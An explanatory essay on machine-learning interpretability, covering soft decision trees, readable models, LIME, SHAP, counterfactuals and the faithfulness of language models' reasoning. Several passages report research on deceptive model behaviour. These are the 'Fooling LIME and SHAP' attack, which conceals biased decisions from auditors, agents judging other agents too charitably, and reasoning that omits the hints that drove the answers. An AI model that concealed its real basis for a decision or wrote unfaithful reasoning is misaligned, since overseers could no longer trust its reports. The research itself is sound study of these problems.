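For a handwritten digit, x is the brightness of every pixel, and w, the node's "filter", holds one weight per pixel. The node multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, then adds up the products and a constant b. The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Frosst and Hinton also multiply the total by a constant to make the decisions less soft. Because the probabilities change smoothly as the weights change, the program can adjust all the nodes together in small steps, as in training a neural network.

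Each endpoint, or leaf, holds a fixed probability for every possible answer. The program learns a number φ for each answer k and sets Qₖ = exp(φₖ) / Σ exp(φ), which makes the probabilities sum to 1. A leaf might assign 95 per cent to "3" and most of the rest to "8". Frosst and Hinton called the leaves "bigots" because each one gives the same distribution to every image that reaches it.

In a tree with two levels of nodes and four leaves, the top node might give an image a 0.9 probability of going right, and the next node on that side a 0.8 probability of going right again. The probability of that path is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The neighbouring leaf gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the two leaves on the left share the remaining 0.10. The tree outputs the distribution at the most probable leaf. The explanation lists the two nodes on the path to that leaf, with the direction taken at each, and omits the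 third node, which is on the left side.

Averaging all four leaves would have been slightly more accurate, but every node would then have contributed to the answer. In a tree with eight levels, the answer would depend on 255 filters instead of 8.

Training minimises a loss that compares each leaf with the target T, the desired probabilities for the image, and weights each leaf by its path probability P:

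L = −Σ P(leaf) × Σ Tₖ log Qₖ(leaf)

The formula printed in the paper takes another logarithm, of a negative sum, which is undefined, so this version follows the paper's description in words. Suppose the image is a 3, the likeliest leaf gives "3" a probability of 0.95, and the other three leaves give it 0.2. The likeliest leaf adds 0.72 × 0.05, or about 0.04, to the loss. Its neighbour adds 0.18 × 1.61, or about 0.29, although the image is much less likely to reach it. Training therefore adjusts the nodes to send 3s away from the neighbouring leaf, or changes that leaf's probabilities.

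Frosst and Hinton added a penalty because training otherwise tended to get stuck with nodes that sent nearly all cases to one side. If α is the average share of cases a node sends right, the penalty is proportional to −(0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α)). This expression is lowest, at 0.69, when the split is even, and reaches 2.31 when 99 per cent of cases go the same way. They halved the penalty's strength at each level down, since an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom, where each node handles few cases.

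The network supplies better targets for training the tree. The true label of an image is just "3", but a trained network might give a probability of 80 per cent to "3" and 15 per cent to "8", which also indicates that this 3 looks rather like an 8. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of true labels and network predictions. The extra information matters most for the lower nodes, which receive only a small fraction of the images.

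On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels reached 94.45 per cent accuracy when trained without the network and 96.76 per cent when distilled from it. The network reached 99.21 per cent. Distillation closed about half of the gap, but the distilled tree still made roughly four times as many errors as the network.

Training on the network's targets also raised accuracy by two or three percentage points on the other datasets. On Connect4, where the task is to predict a board game's outcome from a position, accuracy rose from 78.63 to 80.60 per cent. The paper does not give the network's own accuracy on this task. On Letter, a dataset of numerical measurements of capital letters, accuracy rose from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent, while the group of networks that supplied the targets reached 95.9 per cent.

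Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proved that a program can efficiently extract an explicit decision tree from a neural network if the network implicitly computes one and if simple weighted sums of its internal values reveal the tree's intermediate steps. Many networks compute something that no small tree matches, so this approach can't be expected to produce a readable tree from every network.

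Copying is even harder when one decision leads to the next, as in driving. A small mistake puts the tree in a situation that its teacher's examples didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) use a known bound on the resulting harm, which grows with the square of the number of steps. They train the tree to avoid the most harmful mistakes, instead of counting all disagreements with the teacher equally.

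### Do eight pictures explain anything?

Frosst and Hinton proposed using the tree in place of the network, so the filters on the path produce the answer. That is an advantage over surrogates such as LIME, which imitate a model that stays in use. But Frosst and Hinton reported no test with human readers. Their evidence that the tree is readable consists of pictures of filters and their own comments on them.

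The best of these pictures comes from a small tree with four levels. At one of the lowest nodes, the only digits left are 3 and 8, and the filter responds to the two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. This is a good explanation, and it is contrastive, as Miller recommends. In Connect4, the top filter separates games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre, so the reader learns something about the game.

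These seem to be favourable cases, though. Near the top of the digit tree, a filter has to divide ten digits into two groups that may have no name. The accuracy figures are for trees with eight levels, where a full explanation consists of eight images of 784 weights each. On Letter, the inputs don't form a picture, so the reader would get lists of numbers.

The list of nodes given as an explanation can also omit one that affected the result. Suppose the top node gives the right branch a probability of 0.55, the node on the right splits evenly at 0.5, and the node on the left gives 0.9 to one of its leaves. The best path on the right has a probability of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, and the best on the left has 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The tree goes left, even though its top node gives the right branch a higher probability, because the node on the right, which isn't on the list, splits evenly.

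*Rectified Decision Trees* (2020) describes the soft tree as closer to a tree-shaped neural network and much less interpretable than a standard tree. That seems fair, because a person who can count the eight steps but can't say what each one tests hasn't understood them. Other papers, including *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018), distilled networks into ordinary trees, where each question tests one fact. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) did test its trees with people, who had to answer questions using either a tree or a set of rules.

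### Does readability cost accuracy?

Frosst and Hinton accepted some loss of accuracy in exchange for a readable model. Rudin called it a myth that readability necessarily reduces accuracy. She pointed to a chart in DARPA's announcement of its XAI programme that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose, but had no units and was not based on data.

Her claim is mainly about tables of meaningful facts, such as loan records. She argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions on such data should use a readable model instead of explaining a black box. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any real explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody knows which cases those are.

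Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. The three-rule list from CORELS uses age, sex and prior offences, and its rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Having more entries also creates more chances for mistakes. If clerks have an independent 1 per cent chance of mistyping each of 130 entries, about 73 per cent of the forms contain at least one error. Both COMPAS and the three rules leave out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges can see this by reading the rules, but they may not know it about COMPAS.

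The COMPAS example is limited evidence that readable models can be as accurate as complex ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. A readable model that matches it shows that the secrecy added no accuracy, but a better complex model might still outperform both. Rudin relied on other studies to address that possibility, in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as readable models did.

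*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such ties. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning that two applicants with identical records may behave differently, and then no model can predict both correctly. With noisy data, complex models tend to fit accidents in the training records and do badly on new cases, so analysts have to use simpler ones. Many different models among these perform about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes some simple ones. The argument assumes that the data are noisy enough and that simple models can come close to the complex ones. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes additive models and well-optimised trees.

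Comparisons on tabular data long supported her view. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and disputed the claim that readable models must predict worse. The models they compete with have since improved. Tabular foundation models are large pretrained networks that take in the bank's past loans along with the new application and predict the outcome without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared one of these, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of datasets. The older methods include the explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model, and CatBoost, which combines many trees. The figures are average accuracy in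 per cent.

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |

The additive model scores almost as well as CatBoost except on TALENT, and 1.4 to 5.1 points below the foundation model. Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks hadn't made much progress on many noisy problems because they can't. These averages don't refute her, since the collections may mix noisy problems with clean ones, but they make it hard to argue that readable models generally match the best available ones on tabular data. Eisenberg and colleagues limited training to 1,600 rows, so a bank with a million past loans might see a different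 ranking.

Their own method, TICL³, recovers most of the loss. For each applicant, it uses the foundation model to find up to 400 similar past cases, then fits a linear correction to a formula shared by everyone. Anna would get a list of weights that add up exactly to her score. But her neighbour would get different weights, and the formula wouldn't show why, because the difference comes from how the network chose the similar cases. The regulator would have no single model to read. A faster variant was nearly as accurate, but for 43.8 per cent of the real cases tested, it produced explanations in which every weight was zero.

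Even a real loss of one or two percentage points in accuracy may not decide which model the bank should use. One point is 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 applications, which has to be weighed against the mistakes people find because they can read the model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because their data is kept fixed.

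There is less dispute over images and language, where Rudin agrees that complex neural networks dominate. She attributes this to the lack of noise, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair and additional complexity can therefore keep improving results. The inputs are also an obstacle to readability, since people can discuss a condition like "debts above 40 per cent of income" but not one like "pixel 407 is dark". In 2018 she argued that builders can give image networks some readable structure without losing accuracy, but conceded that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

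### Rules written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used large language models to write readable models. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents the CLIPPER system, which shows a language model up to 100 labelled examples and prompts it for one rule, written as a short piece of code. CLIPPER tests the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight of roughly ½ log(p/q), where p and q are the weighted shares of examples the rule covers correctly and incorrectly. It then gives more weight to examples that the rules so far get wrong, draws a new sample and prompts the language model for another rule. To classify a new case, a computer adds the weights of the rules that fit it to a default score, without using the language model.

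The rule sets were short, with medians between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the set-up. With 1,200 training examples from each of seven tables, CLIPPER had an average error of 22.5 per cent. A conventional rule-search program averaged 23.4 per cent when it was also limited to 100 examples at a time, and 22.0 per cent when it could search all the data. The difference was much larger on spam and sentiment tasks with 750 training examples, where rules that test for particular words had an error of 16.4 per cent when the language model wrote them and 26.0 per cent when the conventional program did.

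The advantage seems to come from what the language model learned in training. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless labels, the average error on tables rose from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent. What the model learned can include prejudice. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), which assembles trees from rules suggested by a language model, warns that the trees inherit the model's biases. If the rule set is short, the bank's staff have a chance of spotting a rule that may be biased, such as one about postcodes.

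Readable code can also replace a language model that would otherwise judge every case. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the decision procedure once, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Kumar and colleagues cite a practical example from August 2026, when the evaluation organisation METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying messages. Letting the agents judge the messages directly was less attractive because they tended to describe other agents' behaviour too charitably.

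Some systems combine a model people can read with one they can't. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a decision tree gradually takes over from a language model that supervises another system. The tree acts on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and it passes cases back to the language model where its rules are repeatedly contradicted. People can print and audit the tree, but the cases it passes back still depend on a model they can't read.

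Extracting rules from a language model's internal workings is harder. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers short rules from language models that others have trained to classify text, but most of the rules' predictive power comes from internal activations that don't correspond literally to anything in the text. As with the filters in the soft tree, a reader can follow how the conditions combine without knowing what each one means.

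## What can be explained about a model that nobody can read?

Suppose the bank keeps its neural network because no short model is as accurate. Nobody can understand the network by reading its weights, but the bank's staff can run it on Anna's application as often as they like, changing a fact or two each time to see how the score changes. Most post-hoc explanations come from experiments like these. Rudin objected that any such explanation must be wrong somewhere. Where it is wrong depends on the method and on how people interpret the explanation.

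### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) shows which parts of an input counted for or against an output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave much like a short weighted sum near any one case.

One of their examples was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. To explain its verdict on one post, LIME describes the post as a list of the words in it, whatever the classifier itself uses. It then deletes words at random to make thousands of altered copies, and runs the classifier on each copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more. Each copy z gets the weight

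π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original post, D is the distance between the two, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02. Finally, LIME looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's output and g may use at most K words. It picks the K words with one standard statistical method (Lasso) and computes their weights with another (least squares). These words and weights are the explanation. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

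The newsgroup classifier correctly classified 94 per cent of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards. In a more formal test on models that used at most ten known words per case, LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words.

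Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits of their own method. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it. Someone also has to choose σ, which determines what counts as "near". Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) raised. In the experiments of *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as those of its main alternative, SHAP.

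### SHAP

SHAP explains an applicant's score by assigning each fact in her application a share of the difference between her score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

A model that uses only an applicant's income and debt record can show how SHAP divides credit between inputs. With neither known, the model's expected approval score for one applicant is 0.30. The score is 0.50 with only his income known, 0.40 with only his debt record known, and 0.80 with both known. Income therefore adds 0.20 if it is revealed first and 0.40 if it is revealed second, and SHAP credits it with the average, 0.30. The debt record adds 0.10 if it is revealed first and 0.30 if second, so its credit is 0.20. The two credits add up to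 0.50, the difference between 0.30 and 0.80.

The two facts add only 0.20 and 0.10 on their own, so the remaining 0.20 of the gap comes from having both. SHAP splits that 0.20 equally between them, and someone who sees only the credits can't tell that it came from the combination.

With M facts, or features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

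The sum runs over every set S of other features, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee listed three requirements: the credits add up to the score, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute at least as much as before in every combination. Only this formula meets all three. LIME doesn't meet them with its usual settings, but it produces Shapley values when it weights its altered copies in a particular way, a version called Kernel SHAP.

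To compute v(S), a program can't simply leave the debt record out, because the network needs a value for every input. It has to substitute other applicants' debt records and average the results. If it draws them from all applicants, some combinations will describe people who could hardly exist. If it draws them only from applicants with similar incomes, a feature that the model ignores can be given credit just because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

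Computing time is a problem too. Thirty features form more than a billion sets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so no efficient general method is known. Programs therefore sample some of the sets or use shortcuts for particular models, such as trees.

SHAP values divide the gap between an applicant's score and the average score among the model's inputs. People most often misread an input's SHAP value as a forecast of how the score would change if that input changed. Suppose income is the model's only input, so that its SHAP value is the whole gap. An applicant with an average score then gets a SHAP value of zero for income, even if a small pay rise would raise her score steeply.

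### Counterfactual explanations

What Anna learned, that debts of 39 per cent of her income would have got her approved, is a counterfactual explanation, a form that *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed with European data protection law in mind. It gives a small change to the facts that would have changed the output, with everything else held constant. To find one, a program looks for the altered application x′ that minimises

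λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f is the model, y′ is the score Anna wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program raises λ until the altered application scores close enough to y′. The distance d is the sum of the changes, each divided by how much that fact typically varies among applicants. Without this division, a change of one year would count the same as a change of one euro.

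A person can check the result by running the model on x′, whereas explanations from LIME or SHAP can't be checked this way. But many altered applications may be approved. Suppose Anna would also have been approved after three more years in her job. If applicants' debt ratios typically vary by 8 points and their time in a job by 4 years, the debt change has a distance of 4/8 = 0.5 and the job change 3/4 = 0.75, so the program reports the debt change. If debt ratios varied by only 4 points, it would report the job change instead, even with the same model and the same application from Anna.

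The 2017 paper therefore recommended giving people several different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can pick a single counterfactual that is enough to contest a decision, and that people should be able to query the model repeatedly themselves. Repeated queries would pose some privacy risk, and many people wouldn't know which queries could produce useful evidence. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), researchers also have no clear guidelines for comparing counterfactuals, beyond checking that the output changes.

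A true counterfactual can still mislead. If the smallest change found for Anna involves her debts, that isn't evidence that her race or age played no part, as the 2017 paper warned. The altered application may also describe an impossible person, since researchers use the same search for the smallest change that flips an output to construct images that fool a classifier. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports from earlier studies that counterfactuals computed for one model often fail on another that is just as accurate, so Anna could pay off her debts and still be refused after the bank retrains its model.

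### Saliency maps, examples and concepts

A saliency map colours the pixels of an image by how much they mattered to the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how fast the score for "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradients can be close to zero where the score has levelled off, even for pixels that clearly matter. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline b, often an all-black image, to the real image x:

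IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The results add up to the difference between the two scores, much as SHAP's credits do. But a black pixel has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0, so it gets no credit even if it is part of a blackbird.

An example-based explanation might show Anna past applicants the network treats as similar to her, or the training records that influenced its output most. Loan officers find cases easy to discuss, but they may not see why the network treats two applicants as similar. Influence is also hard to measure, because retraining the network without each record in turn would take far too long, and the usual mathematical shortcut relies on assumptions that deep networks don't meet.

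Concept-based explanations use ideas people already have, such as stripes. In TCAV, a method Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two groups. The score is the share of zebra pictures for which shifting the activity slightly in that direction makes the output "zebra" more likely. The researcher has to choose the concept in advance, and the direction may represent something else that the striped pictures have in common.

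### Checking explanations against the model

A saliency map that highlights a bird may be weak evidence of what a network has learned, because any program might highlight the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

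Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which makes coarser maps from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were random. The maps therefore can't help anyone find a fault in the weights. They looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

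Randomizing the top layers left the signed values in Integrated Gradients maps almost uncorrelated with the original values, but people could still make out the bird after several more layers had been randomized. The method multiplies gradients by the image itself, so the image remains visible in the maps.

These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them doesn't prove that a method is good. The results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still run the original weight test on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

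In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) asked whether a dishonest company could control its own explanations. LIME and SHAP both query a model with altered cases, which tend to look unlike real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the altered cases, then built a model that decided by race or gender alone for real people but used a harmless feature for cases the detector flagged as artificial.

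When the disguise was a single harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every test case in the COMPAS data on defendants and in a dataset on crime in American communities, and for 91 per cent of cases in a German credit dataset. SHAP did slightly better, but it still failed to rank race or gender first in 84 per cent of COMPAS cases, all the community cases and 85 per cent of the German ones. The disguise also changed more decisions in the SHAP experiments, where the two-part model agreed with the openly biased one on only 75 to 91 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent in the LIME experiments.

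A regulator who compared refusal rates between groups of real applicants would probably have caught these models, because their bias towards real people was unchanged, or nearly so. The attack shows that an explanation computed from artificial cases is poor evidence when the company being audited has something to hide. Researchers were still proposing defences in 2025, including *SHLIME*.

SHAP can also go wrong when nobody is trying to deceive. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 patterns in a language model's internal activity with the effects of artificially changing each pattern. For a simple linear classifier that reads these patterns, SHAP's importance ratings correlated at 0.256 with the measured effects. For the direction of the effect, up or down, SHAP's correlation was −0.054, statistically indistinguishable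 from zero, while the classifier's own weights reached 0.410.

### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one and against it in the other.

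Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in the same position in both lists. Agreement was both strongest and weakest on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The team also showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either gave a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

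Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Suppose a model adds 2 points to the score for every thousand euros of income, the average income is 40,000 euros, and Anna earns 37,000. The gradient for income is +2, because earning more would raise her score. Her SHAP value for income is 2 × (37 − 40) = −6, because her income is below average. Both values are correct, but a data scientist who compared their signs would see a contradiction.

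Measures of faithfulness also disagree with one another. One popular test, comprehensiveness, deletes the features an explanation names and checks how far the model's score falls. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those features and checks whether the score holds up. Suppose a model approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. The explanation "high income" gets full marks for sufficiency, since income alone would get him approved, but none for comprehensiveness, since he would be approved without it.

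Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, and that a third, which tests whether an explanation predicts changes in the score, can conflict with both. They attributed the disagreement to ambiguity in the explanations. "High income" might mean that the approval depended on income or that income was enough for it, and nobody can test the explanation until someone specifies which. This seems right to me only if the setting determines which meaning applies, and often it leaves several possible.

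Even a single measure can give unstable results. Deleting a pixel means replacing it with something, such as noise or a plausible filling, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of saliency methods depends heavily on the replacement. Other measures favour particular methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that SHAP automatically passes any test of whether the credits add up to the gap in the score.

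### Limits that no better algorithm removes

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about the problem of the average applicant. It covers every method that is complete (the credits add up to the gap between the score and the baseline average) and linear (if the model adds up separate effects, each feature is credited only for its own), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The gap depends on how the model scores people very unlike Anna. So if the model is flexible enough, someone could change those people's scores to give income any amount of credit, without changing the score of anyone similar to Anna.

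Now suppose Anna wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her score, and she has only the attribution to go on. Any rule she uses has one success rate for detecting a rise and another for detecting a fall. By the theorem, these two rates, each taken for the least favourable model, can't add up to more than 1, which is the total she would get by tossing a coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since attributions might work better on real networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method did about as badly as guessing.

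This kind of result also applies to counterfactuals. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) compare all the models that would give Anna the same score with the subset that would also give her the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the subset is less complex, by a standard measure from learning theory. SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size, and gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general. If the model's output can change sharply between 38 and 39 per cent, Anna can't infer from knowing that 39 per cent would have been enough whether 38 per cent would have been too.

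In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found a further limit that arises when a model is retrained. Income and debt ratio are strongly correlated in lending data, so two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking of features by importance that stays the same for both models must then be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had importance rankings that were unstable in this way.

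Defenders of these methods reply, among other things, that SHAP was built to divide up a score, and that Bilodeau's theorem shows only that it is a bad tool for predicting the effect of a change. They are right about the theorem, but many people use SHAP to make those predictions.

Other replies repair the methods. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases in which a feature that matters gets a SHAP value of zero. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces such cases to the quantity v(S) rather than to Shapley's formula, and replaces v(S) with a quantity derived from logic. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives credit to groups of correlated features instead of single ones. Günther and colleagues show that explanations become informative if the developer also guarantees, for example, that small changes in the input can't change the score much, or that the explanation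 holds for everyone in a stated range around Anna.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which cut reversals in the ranking to under 1 per cent. This suits a scientist who wants to know what the data support, but it suits Anna less well because the bank used only one model to refuse her, and the average partly reflects models it didn't use. The bank could fix that by using all 25 models to decide.

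*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. Agreement is convenient, but the methods can all agree on a wrong explanation.

### What people still use them for

Despite all this, the methods are still used. In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must state the principal reasons, and the official commentary requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for identifying these reasons, which researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. It uses a form of SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, and names those with the largest shares. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice leaves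 out the forecasts at which SHAP is worst. But the reasons can depend on which reference profile the bank chooses.

SHAP is also useful for monitoring. A bank waits years to learn whether its borrowers repay, but it can see at once if the pattern of SHAP values among new applicants starts to differ from that among earlier ones. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) develops this idea and finds that LIME detects such shifts about as well but is slower and can be less stable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) prefers SHAP to LIME for similar reasons when inspecting models for unequal treatment. Such inspections need some care because the quality of the explanations can also differ between groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six methods, and for each, explanation quality differed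 significantly by gender in about half or more of the combinations of model, dataset and measure.

An explanation used to find faults, LIME's original purpose, only has to suggest where to look. If it highlights snow, an engineer can photograph a husky on grass and see how the model classifies it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing models this way more generally, by deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model many times to find out. To learn whether a higher income would help Anna, the bank can raise the income on her application in small steps and record the score at each step.

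## Can language models explain themselves, or must we look inside them?

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the bank gave Anna's application to one of these models, a loan officer could type "Why did you refuse her?" and receive a clear paragraph about debts and late payments, without needing LIME or SHAP.

The model generates that paragraph the same way it generates any other text. Training pushes it towards text that resembles human writing and that people rate highly. A sensible account of a loan refusal does well by both standards even if the model refused Anna because of her postcode, so the fluency of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

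Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude adds two numbers and found two calculations running side by side, one for the rough size of the total and one for its last digit. But Claude described its method as carrying the 1, as schoolchildren learn to do, Inc. Russia reported in April 2025.

Claude gave that description after it had answered, so the description can't have influenced the sum. It could still have been accurate, but nothing in the process ensures this. Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, comes before the answer. Each token becomes input for the ones after it, so this text can affect the answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a great deal of it, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. But a model may settle on an answer in the first few lines and then write a page of reasoning that doesn't change it.

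### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential test of language models' written reasoning in 2023. They planted an irrelevant cue in the prompt, such as a remark suggesting one of the answers, or worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then wrote out their reasoning and answered. On 13 tasks, the cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, while their reasoning supported the answer the cue favored on other grounds. The team read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the cue.

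In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that, unlike the earlier ones, had been trained to reason at length: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and whenever a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them in less than 2 per cent of cases.

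Young extended the test to twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or one hidden in the question's metadata. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did.

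The rate depends on what researchers count as acknowledgement, so the higher scores can't be taken as progress since 2025. When Young ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On answers suggested by the user, some of the classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance.

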